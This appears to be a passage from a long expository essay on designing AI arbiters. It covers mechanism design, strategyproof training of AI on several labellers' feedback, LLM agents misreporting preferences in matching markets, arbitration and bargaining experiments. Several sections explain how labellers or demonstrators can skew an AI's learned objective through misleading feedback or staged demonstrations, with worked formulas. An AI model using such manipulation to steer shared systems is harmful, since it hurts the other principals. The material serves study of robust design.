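Suppose an arbiter asks both for their values, arranges a sale if Ana's report is at least as high as Ben's, and sets the price halfway between the reports. Both have a reason to lie, since Ana can lower the price by reporting less and Ben can raise it by reporting more. In one equilibrium, Ana reports 2v/3 + 1/12 when her value is v, and Ben reports 2c/3 + 1/4 when his is c.

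Ben's reports are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If Ana raises her report b slightly, she gains v − b on each extra trade but pays half the increase on every trade she would have made anyway, which happens when Ben reports between 1/4 and b. She stops raising it when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

With these reports, they trade only when v is at least 1/4 more than c. The average gain is

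∫ from 1/4 to 1 of g(1 − g) dg = 9/64

The parties get about 84 per cent of the ideal gains from trade. They lose 44 per cent of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones worth less than 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme does better if it is voluntary (each party expects to do at least as well with it as without it) and self-financing (it needs no outside money).

By the revelation principle, an arbiter can get the same result with honest reports. It promises to arrange a sale only if Ana's value, v, is at least 1/4 more than Ben's, c, at a price of (v + c)/3 + 1/6. Suppose the pump is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben, and both tell the truth. Their reports show that a price of 0.5 would benefit them both, but the arbiter must still refuse the deal. If it allowed such deals, people with more to gain from a sale would report Ana's or Ben's value instead of their own.

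The theorem applies only when it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the pump was worth at least 0.6 to Ana and at most 0.4 to Ben, the arbiter could always set a price of 0.5 without asking either of them what it was worth. The loss also shrinks towards zero in markets with many buyers and sellers of ordinary goods, but for shared goods such as the dam it grows with the number of people.

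### Paying for honesty

The usual way to make honesty safe without giving up the best outcome is to charge principals for their influence. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and makes each principal pay for the loss their presence causes the others.

Suppose the utilities in the valley example are thousands of dollars. With honest reports, the arbiter picks the compromise. Without Ana, Ben would have had his favourite plan, worth 1 to him, instead of the compromise, worth 0.6, so Ana pays the difference of 0.4. Ben pays 0.3, because without him Ana would have had 1 instead of 0.7. Each of them comes out 0.3 ahead. If Ana now claims that the compromise is worth only 0.5 to her, she gets plan A but pays 0.8, because Ben is left with 0.2. She comes out only 0.2 ahead, so lying no longer benefits her.

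The payment works because Ana ends up with her own true value plus Ben's reported value, minus an amount that her report cannot affect. She therefore wants the arbiter to maximise the sum of those two values, which it does if she tells the truth. In simple cases, such as the sale of one item, the winner pays a threshold price, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, recall the classical result that threshold payments make honesty a dominant strategy when a single number describes each bidder's preferences and raising a bid never makes the bidder less likely to win.

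In the valley, Ana and Ben pay 0.7 of the 1.3 that the compromise is worth to them. If the arbiter refunded each of them what they had paid, the payments would no longer deter lies. Unless the money buys something else they value, both would have been better off letting the arbiter pick one of them at random.

In other cases the scheme collects too little. Each unit of the dam costs 1 and is worth 0.7 to each of them, so each pays the 0.3 that the other's value doesn't cover, and somebody else has to pay the remaining 0.4. If the same total value of 1.4 were spread equally over four or more people, nobody's report would be decisive and the scheme would collect nothing. For the pump, Ana would pay Ben's value and Ben would receive Ana's, so the shortfall on each sale would equal the whole gain from it, or 1/6 on average. Under Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions, any voluntary scheme that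 makes every worthwhile trade needs at least this large a subsidy.

Ana and Ben do not need the subsidy if they commit to a deal before they learn what the pump is worth to them. Suppose they agree that whoever reports the higher value will have the pump, and that Ana will pay Ben 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 on the reported values, whether or not a sale takes place. If Ben is honest and Ana reports r, she gets the pump with probability r, which is worth vr to her, and her report adds r²/2 to what she pays. Since vr − r²/2 is largest when r = v, she does best by being honest. The same is true for Ben, so they make every worthwhile trade, and each expects to gain 1/12. But if the pump turns out to be worthless to Ana, she still pays 1/12 on average and gets nothing, so she would back out if she could. An arbiter could recover the lost trades if its principals commit in advance, but only by holding people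 to deals they have come to regret.

Any scheme of this kind also needs principals who value money similarly and can afford to pay; otherwise the rich count for more. Principals can also exploit Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments by lying together. If the dam were worth only 0.3 to each of the two principals, they should not build it, and neither could gain by lying alone. But if both claimed it was worth 1, the arbiter would build it and charge them nothing.

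### Training an AI on several people's feedback

Developers of AI systems already face a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare pairs of an AI's answers, and developers train the AI to give answers the labellers would prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when labellers want different things and answer strategically. The trained AI is then like a settlement they all have to share. The work is entirely theoretical and rules out payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider "often impractical".

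They represent each answer by its features and each labeller by a weight on every feature. In one of their examples, answer a has half a unit of each of two features, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. One labeller cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. With honest feedback, a wins because its total utility is 1 and b's is 3/4. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, a's reported total falls to 1/2 and b wins. Her utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other labeller's falls from 1/2 to 0.

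A single strategic labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose all labellers but one like answer a and get almost nothing from answer b. The last labeller gets nothing from a and a tiny amount from b. Answer b also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, so the last labeller claims to care about that feature as strongly as the system allows. Answer b wins, and almost all the value is lost. This is a worst case, in which the others' preferences are so mild that their combined strength only equals the strongest claim one labeller may make. A developer could limit the damage by putting everyone's reports on a common scale, but that alone would not stop people from lying.

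Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that a strategyproof training method cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare with k labellers. For methods that don't use randomness, the proof turns any election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer, and each labeller values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between only two answers. If it follows one labeller, that labeller's favourite may be almost worthless to everyone else, while their second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then gets a total value of about 1 when almost k was possible. If it only ever chooses between two answers, both may be almost worthless to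 everybody.

For methods that use chance, the bound comes from a case where each labeller has a different favourite but all have the same second choice. Everyone values this shared answer nearly as much as their favourite, so it is worth almost k in total, but a method that picks a labeller at random and follows their favourite never chooses it. A strategyproof method could instead pick at random from one labeller's top two answers, and would then choose the shared answer half the time. The bound still holds if there are enough possible answers, because the shared answer can be further down everyone's list and still be worth nearly as much to them. These are worst cases, and when labellers mostly agree, following one of them at random does little harm.

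Kleine Buening and colleagues do better by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight for each feature separately, and trains the AI to score well under those medians, allowing cautiously for errors in the estimates. They assume that the AI can increase or decrease any feature without affecting the others. It then maximizes every feature with a positive median and minimizes the rest. A labeller who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, for the same reason that the neighbour gained nothing by claiming to want noise until 3 a.m.

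The method would be strategyproof if it used everyone's exact reported weights. Because it estimates them from a limited number of comparisons, a labeller can still gain a little by lying. The upper limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. The upper limit on the welfare loss has one part that falls as labellers join and another that rises in proportion to their number. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

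The welfare guarantee also depends on the median being close to the average. This is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if a few people care much more than the rest. Suppose nine in ten labellers mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and the rest want it badly, with a weight of 2. The total is positive, but the median is negative, so the AI will avoid the feature however many labellers there are. The assumption that features are independent is also an obstacle to using the method in an arbiter. Ana's water and Ben's water are not independent, because more of one means less of the other.

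### Lies that are too hard to find

Some researchers who design AI tools for coordination accept the theorems but doubt that they are so damaging in practice. Like Aziz and colleagues, they think many useful lies may be too much trouble to work out. They suggest that designers could aim for rules under which lying is rarely worthwhile, gains little, or is hard to get right, though they admit this may not work.

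*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI systems report preferences on someone else's behalf. Hoshino and colleagues had language models act as five applicants, each ranking five places, such as jobs or schools. They gave the models everyone's preferences and the matching rule, and let them report any ranking. They ran each combination of rule, setting and preferences 100 times.

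Under deferred acceptance, places hold applicants provisionally until better ones apply. The rule is strategyproof, meaning that no applicant can gain by lying. In the markets that Hoshino and colleagues compared with an experiment on people, the models told the truth 95 per cent of the time, while the people did so about 55 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the models' reports were also honest under another strategyproof rule, which lets applicants choose in random order.

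The Boston mechanism, once used to assign pupils to public schools in Boston, is not strategyproof. Each school permanently fills its places with pupils who ranked it first before it considers anyone else. A pupil who ranks a popular school first and misses out may find their second choice already full, so ranking a safer school first can get them a better place. The models often lied under this rule, and those that did tended to get places they preferred. Under a modified form of deferred acceptance, in which some lies help but are hard to work out, the models told the truth 87 per cent of the time, and their lies often left them worse off.

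There is therefore some support for the hope that lies will be too hard to find when a rule is complicated, but none when the profitable lie is simple, as Ana's is. The models knew everyone's preferences, which made lying easier for them than it would be for most principals. On the other hand, one model ran with its reasoning turned off, the other was a small, fast one, and stronger models have appeared since. The models sometimes mentioned dominant strategies unprompted, which suggests that they can draw on what economists have published about a rule, and an arbiter's rule would also be well studied.

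Complexity is also a drawback. Top trading cycles, in which applicants swap their priorities for places, is strategyproof, yet one of the two models was honest only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether such models had misunderstood the rule or overthought it. In some settings, fewer than half of the results under this rule were efficient. Principals may also not trust a hard-to-exploit rule enough to answer honestly. And if only a few principals can find the profitable lies, they gain at the expense of the others.

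The difficulty of finding a profitable lie also depends on who is searching. Some designers train neural networks to act as settlement rules and measure honesty by having a program search for the most profitable lie. An and Du warn that a weak search misses lies, so a rule can seem to prevent profitable lies in training but fail against a stronger search. A principal whose AI is more capable than the designers' could run that stronger search. Designers can instead build honesty into the network's structure, but this limits the kinds of rules it can learn.

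## How misreporting to an arbiter differs from bluffing

People exaggerate in ordinary negotiations too, and still make plenty of deals. A bluff is a false signal to the other side about what one would accept or do. Ana is bluffing if she tells Ben that she has an imaginary well and will walk away unless she gets 60 per cent of the river, and misreporting if she tells an arbiter about the same well. Ben has defences against a bluff that he gives up when he lets an arbiter divide the river, so people's long experience of haggling is not a fair guide to the harm that misreporting can do.

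### Testing a claim by refusing

In a negotiation, Ana has to deceive Ben, the person her lie would hurt. He has good reason to doubt her, and he can test her by offering half the river and waiting. If she really had a well, waiting would do her little harm. Since she has none, her fields dry out, and she will probably accept his offer before long. Delay hurts a liar more than an honest person, so Ben learns something from how long she holds out. But his own fields get no water while he waits, so a bluff can still succeed if he can't wait long enough to test it.

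An arbiter uses Ana's claim as an input to a calculation. Ben may never see the claim, and he has already agreed to accept the result, so he cannot test her by refusing. He could tell the arbiter that Ana has no well, but he would have a reason to say that even if she had one.

Bluffing also takes more effort. Ana has to keep turning down offers she would like to accept, until Ben gives in. She only has to make one false statement to mislead an arbiter that relies on reports.

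The bluffer is better off in one respect, because she can retreat. If Ben calls her bluff, Ana can say that she has thought it over and take the half. She may lose some credibility, but she still gets her water. If she misreports to an arbiter instead, she can't take back her report once the settlement binds her. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) describes a ploy where this matters. A bargainer who knows that the other side badly wants something pretends to want it too, and risks ending up with most of it instead of the good she really wants.

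Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing the river water and the pasture again, but each now values every unit of the same good equally. Ana values all the water at 3 and all the pasture at 1, while Ben values the water at 1 and the pasture at 3. If both report honestly, a Nash arbiter gives Ana all the water and Ben all the pasture.

| Ana's claim | What she gets | True value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Water is worth three times as much as pasture (honest) | All the water | 3 |
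| Pasture is worth twice as much as water | All the water and a quarter of the pasture | 3.25 |
| Pasture is worth four times as much as water | Two thirds of the pasture and no water | 0.67 |

The modest lie helps Ana, but the greedy one makes her look even keener on pasture than Ben is, so the arbiter gives her the pasture and Ben the river. In a negotiation, she would hear Ben offer her the pasture and could change her story before agreeing.

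### Overstated fallbacks

Ana's imaginary well is an overstated fallback, which is the misreport most like a bluff. To leave risk out of it, suppose that her utility is now linear, like Ben's. Write d₁ for the fallback Ana claims and d₂ for the one Ben claims. If Ana's share is x, the arbiter maximises

(x − d₁) × (1 − x − d₂)

The two gains always add up to 1 − d₁ − d₂, and their product is largest when they are equal. Ana's share is therefore

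x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2

| Ana's share of the river | Ben claims 0 | Ben claims 0.2 | Ben claims 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana claims 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Ana claims 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Ana claims 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | no settlement |

By claiming 0.2 instead of the true 0, Ana gets 0.6 of the river instead of half. As long as there is a settlement, she gains half of whatever she adds to her claim. But if she claims 0.6 and Ben claims 0.5, together they seem to need more than the whole river. The arbiter finds no possible deal, and both get nothing, although almost any division would have been better for both. Two negotiators who made the same claims could also get stuck, but one of them could still back down.

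If Ana knew Ben's claim, she would claim everything it left over. When he claims 0.3, she can claim 0.7 and get 0.7. Any two claims that add up to exactly 1 are an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict who gets the larger share. If she has to guess, she must weigh a larger share against the risk of no settlement. Suppose she thinks Ben's claim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A claim of d then brings her an average share of

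(1 − d)(1 + 3d)/4

This is largest when d is 1/3. She then gets a third of the river on average, compared with a quarter if she is honest, but one time in three there is no settlement.

If Ana and Ben expected the arbiter to ask for new reports whenever their claims were incompatible, they would lose nothing by claiming too much at first. They would start high and come down slowly, each hoping the other would move faster, and the arbiter would only relay offers while they haggled.

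### The argument that there is no deep difference

By the revelation principle, an arbiter that takes honest reports can reproduce any equilibrium of haggling, because it can bluff on Ana's and Ben's behalf. If Ana's bluff would have failed one time in four, the arbiter's bluff for her fails just as often. She and Ben do as well as they would have by haggling, so it seems that the losses come from private information and that the procedure makes no difference.

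*Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration* gives an example of such a match. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling, two people take turns proposing a division for as long as it takes to agree. The paper's procedure has only three periods. The parties submit offers one after the other, and each may accept the other's. If neither does, an arbitrator picks the offer with the higher Nash product. The outcome is the same as in Rubinstein's model. However, his bargainers know each other's preferences, so this match does not test what happens when people can lie about them.

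A mediator can sometimes do better than open talk. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies competing firms that report private information to a mediator, which recommends a non-binding price to each. Suppose each firm knows only its own demand. A firm would like its rivals to charge more, so it has a reason to claim its demand is strong. The mediator can offset this by giving useful information to firms that admit to weak demand. When all of them report weak demand, it sometimes tells them so, which helps them set their own prices. If the firms announced their demand publicly, every firm would hear every report whatever it said itself, so information could not serve as a reward for admitting to weak demand.

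Mediation works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. If the firms' private information is about their costs instead, no mediator can get useful honest reports from them. Dai and Merotto prove that even when mediation works, the firms' best total profit is strictly lower than it could be if the mediator did not have to make honesty worthwhile. These results support the view that private information causes the losses, but also show that the choice of procedure can matter.

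### Whether the arbiter will keep its promise

An arbiter that reproduces haggling must also reproduce its failures. In the sale of the pump, for instance, it had to refuse some deals that would have benefited both Ana and Ben. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that something similar usually happens when people divide several goods and would otherwise risk losing out by being honest.

In their example, two people divide food and sports equipment. One of them is either passionate about both, especially the equipment, or mildly interested in both and prefers the food. The ideal division gives him nearly everything if he is passionate and very little if he is not, so he would always claim to be passionate. To make honesty worthwhile, the arbiter has to give him more when he admits to being only mildly interested and make the passionate claim less rewarding. The least wasteful way to do the latter is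 to give him too much equipment and too little food when he claims to be passionate, since that mixture would appeal least to someone who is faking. If he really is passionate, he still gets this mixture, and both people would gain if he traded some of his equipment for some of the other person's food.

If people know in advance that the arbiter will correct the division, the mixture no longer deters anyone from lying, even though the correction looks harmless once they have told the truth. As Pratt and Zeckhauser put it, "the whole problem collapses in upon itself". Getting honest reports with the least loss requires a binding commitment not to renegotiate.

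Hagglers can pass up a good deal more easily than an arbiter can. When Ana and Ben fail to agree on a price for the pump, each may believe that the other's last offer was as far as they could go. The arbiter has both true values, so it can tell when it is refusing a good deal. If its purpose is to find the best outcome for its principals, it has a strong reason to allow the sale.

Suppose Ana expects the arbiter to break its promise and goes back to shading her report. An arbiter that understands the game could work out her true value from the shaded figure and still arrange the sale on terms it considers fair. Her next defence would be to give the same report for a wide range of values, so that the arbiter could not tell which was hers. The arbiter may then know less about her value than if it had kept its promise.

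The arbiter also has to let people benefit from what they know. To make honest reporting safe in the original river example, it must give Ana a sixth of the river more than she would get from the Nash division based on honest reports, even if its principles favour that division.

One reply is that software can stick to a rule more reliably than a person can. Its designers can publish the settlement rule, let the principals check it and leave out any option to reconsider. This would help, but whoever controls the software could still change it, and the principals could undo the settlement themselves. If the two people in the example may trade after the arbiter has finished, they can simply swap equipment for food. To preserve the incentive to report honestly, someone would have to forbid that trade, even though it is voluntary and harms neither of them.

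Another reply concerns how the arbiter makes decisions. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare its situation to Newcomb's problem, in which a being that is very good at predicting people lets you take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and another containing 1,000 dollars. The being has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents are fixed, taking both boxes seems to gain you 1,000 dollars, yet people who reason this way usually find the closed box empty. For the arbiter, the principals are the predictors, and they have already told the truth or lied by the time it chooses. An arbiter that does what is best now will correct the division, while one that chooses in the way it would be best for the principals to have predicted will leave the division alone. This answers the objection only if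 the principals can tell which kind of arbiter they are dealing with.

An arbiter that settles many disputes also has a reputation to protect, since every broken promise gives later principals a reason to lie. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that such an arbiter could limit how often anyone may claim a strong preference. If Ana can say "this one really matters" in only one dispute out of five, she has a reason to save the claim for when it is true. Such a limit doesn't help when the only dispute is a single division of a river.

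An arbiter can therefore match haggling if its designers build it to leave some good deals unmade. But the arbiters people usually propose are meant to find the best settlement they can, given everything they have learned. The equivalence fails for these arbiters because parties who report honestly risk a worse settlement.

### Human arbitrators

Companies and unions already let a human arbitrator impose terms on them. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may choose any award. If she split the difference between the two sides' demands, a union that asked for another dollar an hour would get another 50 cents, however high its demand already was. The employer would have the same reason to offer less.

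A Nash arbiter has this weakness when it relies on claimed fallbacks. With linear utilities, d₁ is the least Ana says she would accept, and 1 − d₂ is the most Ben says he could give her. Her share, (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, is halfway between the two.

In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1986) had practising arbitrators decide 25 hypothetical cases. The results supported a model in which the arbitrator forms a view of the right award from the facts alone, then compromises between that view and the two offers. In this model, the weight of the offers depends on how far apart they are. If an arbitrator gives less weight to offers that are very far apart, extreme demands gain less, but a moderate exaggeration still moves the award in the exaggerator's favour as long as the offers have some weight.

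Final-offer arbitration deals with exaggeration by preventing the arbitrator from compromising. Each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose between them, so an extreme demand will probably lose to a reasonable one. Farber and Bazerman found that arbitrators chose the offer closer to their own view, and that this view was much the same as under conventional arbitration.

How far apart the offers end up depends on how well the parties can predict the arbitrator's view. Suppose they expect it to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The union demands u, the employer offers e, and the arbitrator picks the demand if her own figure is above the midpoint, (u + e)/2. If the union asks for one cent more, it gains a cent whenever it wins, which is half the time when the offers lie equally far from m. But the midpoint moves up by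 half a cent, so the union loses the cases in which the arbitrator's figure falls within that half cent, and each of these costs it u − e. The gain and the loss balance when

1/2 = (u − e) × f(m)/2, so u − e = 1/f(m)

Here f(m) is the height of the bell curve at its centre, which is 1/(s√(2π)), so the offers are s√(2π), or about 2.5s, apart. Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* derives the equilibrium offers in general, and Trainor's *Final-Offer Arbitration* works out this gap for the normal distribution. If the expected wage is 20 dollars an hour and s is 1 dollar, the union asks for about 21.25 and the employer offers about 18.75. If s is only 10 cents, the offers are about 25 cents apart.

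The offers do not converge unless the parties can predict the arbitrator perfectly. According to Armstrong (2004), a variant called combined arbitration should make them converge anyway, at least in theory and for parties that don't mind risk. If the arbitrator's own figure lies between the two offers, she must choose one of them. Otherwise, she awards her own figure. A union therefore loses less by making a modest demand, because it still gets a higher wage if the arbitrator's figure is above both offers.

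An AI arbiter with a published rule might be very predictable, and a simulator like the American Arbitration Association's would make it more predictable still. Under final-offer arbitration, extreme demands should then nearly disappear. But the offers would be guesses about the arbiter's view, so it could learn almost nothing from them about what the parties want. That is fine if the arbiter can judge from facts that neither side controls. If its view depends on reported fallbacks, Ana can lie about the well and then make a reasonable-looking offer. Once the arbiter believes that her fallback is 0.2, it considers 0.6 of the river a fair share for her, and both sides' offers move towards 0.6.

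Caution may also put Ana at a disadvantage here. Farber shows that the more risk-averse party submits the more reasonable offer. The arbitrator is then more likely to choose that offer, but the cautious party has asked for less.

### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested how people bargain when each side knows only its own value. The standard experiment works like the sale of the pump, and any trade happens at the price halfway between the buyer's number and the seller's.

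Radner and Schotter (1989) ran eight experiments on this procedure. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports that people captured a large part of the possible gains from trade, though they missed some worthwhile deals. They behaved roughly as they would in the linear equilibrium, where both sides misstate their values by a simple formula.

The same procedure acts as a small arbiter if the instructions ask people to report their values instead of naming prices. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, compared the two versions of the instructions. Their 272 students each played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners. In the main setting, the item cost the seller either 10 or 70 and was worth either 30 or 90 to the buyer. When the gap between value and cost was 80, people traded about 85 per cent of the time. When the gap was 20, they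 traded about 55 per cent of the time if value and cost were both high (90 and 70), and 44 per cent if both were low (30 and 10).

Some people were honest more often when the instructions asked for a report, which suggests that they felt worse about lying than about naming a tough price. The difference was too small to change how much of the possible gains people captured. Possajennikov and Saran also ran sessions in which each person had a one in four chance of facing a computer that always told the truth. People shaded about as much as before, although in theory they had reason to shade more, because they had more to gain from an honest partner and less risk of losing the deal. Both results are slightly reassuring for anyone designing an arbiter, but most people in the experiment still misreported.

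People may misreport their preferences even when honesty is plainly in their interest. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) paid a bonus on every trade. The bonus was large enough that, in effect, the buyer paid the price the seller named and the seller received the price the buyer named. A person's own price then decided only whether the trade happened, so honesty was a dominant strategy. The instructions explained this to the 40 students, who played 50 rounds.

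| Share of all offers | No bonus | Bonus, clearly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' offers that were exactly honest | 9.7% | 30.9% |
| Buyers' offers shaded by more than 5 units | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Sellers' offers that were exactly honest | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| Sellers' offers shaded by more than 5 units | 81.2% | 40.5% |

Some of the buyers' shading didn't hurt them. Buyers' values went up to 200 and sellers' only to 100, so a buyer with a high value could bid well below it and still offer more than any honest seller would ask. But some sellers lost substantial earnings by asking too much. The students became more honest with practice, though not completely. People who are used to haggling may therefore misreport to an arbiter out of habit, even when its rule is strategyproof and someone has told them so.

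People do much better when they can talk before making their offers. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, found that talking, especially face to face, let pairs capture more of the possible gains than they would in equilibrium. The pairs agreed on a price that reflected both of their values, and both submitted it. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication*, also report that people who communicate do better than economic theory predicts, which they explain by one person disclosing something and the other responding in kind. Possajennikov and Saran found that about a tenth of participants submitted their true values when there was no communication.

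Such results seem to break the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for every possible procedure, but their theorem assumes that people lie whenever lying benefits them, and some people do not. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* shows that a small proportion of people who always state their true values and say they are keen to trade can account for the difference. The argument that haggling and arbitration are equivalent relies on the same assumption about lying, so it has little bearing on people who talk to each other and are sometimes honest.

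*Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) also provides evidence from a real market. On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began to let people attach messages to their offers when haggling on the desktop version, but not on the mobile app. The study used this difference to measure the effect of messages. A typical negotiation succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and those who used messages were eight percentage points more likely to reach a deal. The effect grew over the first four weeks, perhaps because people took time to learn to use messages well. The gain was modest, but the messages were between strangers negotiating a single sale.

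Exchanging offers can help people reach a deal even without conversation. Comola and Fafchamps, in *Experimental Evidence on Semistructured Bargaining with Private Information*, compared several forms of bargaining with a sealed-bid auction in a laboratory market. The freest form doubled the proportion of deals, because people revealed information by raising their bids gradually. A one-time report to an arbiter is more like the sealed bid, since it leaves no room for gradual changes.

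### What a simulated negotiation would lose

Suppose an arbiter used the virtual bargaining that Levine and colleagues propose, and relied on Ana's report. The simulated Ana would then have a well, so her fields would stay green when the simulated Ben stalled, and she would hold out and get her 60 per cent. The real Ana would risk nothing while the simulated Ana turned down offers. A longer or more realistic simulation would not expose the lie if it still included the well.

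The designers would also have to decide whether the simulated bargainers may bluff. If the designers allow bluffing, some simulations will end without a deal, and the arbiter will have to announce a failure even though it has information showing that a deal was possible. If they forbid it, the bargainers will honestly exchange whatever Ana and Ben reported, and the settlement will be based on any lies in those reports.

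A simulation would also lose the benefits of conversation. In the experiments, a person who revealed something gave their partner a reason to reveal something in return. The simulated Ana can only reveal what the arbiter already believes about her, even if a language model could write a convincing dialogue.

An arbiter could keep some of these benefits by letting the real Ana and Ben talk and exchange offers before it decides. That would take longer, and they might make little use of the opportunity. Farber found that the range of deals both sides prefer to arbitration shrinks as they become less uncertain about the arbitrator, so a highly predictable arbiter would give them little reason to reach a deal on their own.

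## Acting for the observer: when the arbiter infers preferences from behaviour

An arbiter that distrusted Ana's reports could judge how cautious she is from her farm accounts instead. But once she knows that it reads them, her planting affects her share of the river just as her report did. Armstrong's theorem still applies, since she can choose any settlement that some pattern of planting would produce. Unlike a report, though, planting also affects the farm itself, so she has to give up some of what she wants from it to influence the arbiter.

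Suppose each of Ana's fields can grow a safe crop, which yields 49 per cent of a full harvest, or a risky one, which is equally likely to yield a full harvest or nothing. She is as cautious about harvests as about water, and a full harvest is worth a tenth as much to her as the whole river. The safe crop is then worth 0.07 to her and the risky one 0.05, so she would normally plant the safe one. If she plants the risky crop in a field, she loses 0.02, but the arbiter infers that her exponent is at least 0.97, where 1 would mean no caution at all. It then gives her 49 per cent of the river instead of a third, which raises her utility by about 0.125. She gains overall if the arbiter requires six such fields before making this inference, but not if it requires seven.

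### Naive and strategic conduct

Research on recommendation algorithms, which choose songs or videos for people based on their past behaviour, provides a precise way to define staged behaviour. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way is best for her now. A strategic user chooses the responses that benefit her most overall, given what she thinks the algorithm will learn from them. For example, she may skip a cat video she would enjoy because she expects that watching it would fill her feed with cats.

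Suppose some conduct b is worth u(b) to a principal in itself, and she expects to get v(b) from the settlement if the arbiter sees b.

Naive policy: choose b to maximise u(b)

Strategic policy: choose b to maximise u(b) + v(b)

Conduct is staged if the strategic policy chooses it and the naive policy would not. This depends on what the principal believes about the arbiter, so she can stage her behaviour for an arbiter that does not use it. The definition also suggests two tests. One is to explain to the principal how the algorithm learns, and the other is to tell her that her behaviour will have no later effect. Strategic conduct may change in either test, while naive conduct stays the same.

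People can sometimes act against their preferences without giving anything up. Cen and colleagues point out that a listener may enjoy a song just as much whether they press "like" or "dislike". Such a click is a report, so relying on it instead of on what people say doesn't protect an arbiter from misreporting.

### Staging that helps the observer

Staging can also make the arbiter's picture more accurate. Suppose one summer is so rainy that Ana does not need to irrigate. An arbiter that watched her only that summer would conclude that she has little use for the river. If she irrigates one field anyway, to show how she would use water in a normal year, the arbiter ends up closer to the truth. Staging is helpful if it gives the arbiter a more accurate picture than naive conduct would, and misleading if it gives a less accurate one.

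People have good reason to be helpful when an AI works for them alone. Researchers study this case as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot take turns acting to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal at the start. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's best action depends on both the goal and what the robot currently believes, much as a good teacher's next step depends on what the student already understands.

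Naive behaviour can give the wrong impression even when nobody is trying to deceive. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers someone who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The person decides whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue, and the algorithm tries to maximise listening time. Suppose they listen for an average of 30 minutes when they start on the singer and 10 when they start on calm music. They then have to decline the singer's songs more than two thirds of the time to make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, even though they would enjoy the songs.

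Shirali proves that staging behaviour is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and that the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. The foresight required can be considerable, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces it. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that an arbiter should not simply try to stop people from staging their behaviour.

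### One AI and several demonstrators

People have less reason to be helpful when the AI also works for others. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns a task from several demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a private reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and performs the task once. The AI infers what they want from these demonstrations, then acts to maximize the sum of their rewards, as a utilitarian arbiter would. Gibbard's theorem covers demonstrations as well as votes, so watching people instead of asking them does not remove the limits on strategyproof rules.

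Fickinger and colleagues show that it is easy to work out a useful misleading demonstration when the AI learns by one of a widely used family of methods. These methods describe a demonstration by its features, such as how much time the person spends on each part of a task. They assume that people mostly do what they want, with some random error, and search for the rewards that make the observed demonstrations most likely. When the AI acts on those rewards, its behaviour has, on average, the same features as the average demonstration.

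A person who knows what the others will show can therefore work backwards. With N demonstrators, the best thing to show is

N × (the features of one's own ideal) − (the total of what the others show)

or the nearest thing to it that is possible. A computer can find this demonstration in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

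Suppose an AI will look after an orchard that Ana and Ben share. To learn how much of each day to spend pruning, it watches each of them work for a day and averages the fractions of the day they spend on it. Ana's ideal is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4, so if both are honest, the AI will prune for 0.6 of the day. To get her ideal, Ana would have to prune for 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2 of the day. Since she can't prune for more than a whole day, she prunes all day, and the average rises to 0.7.

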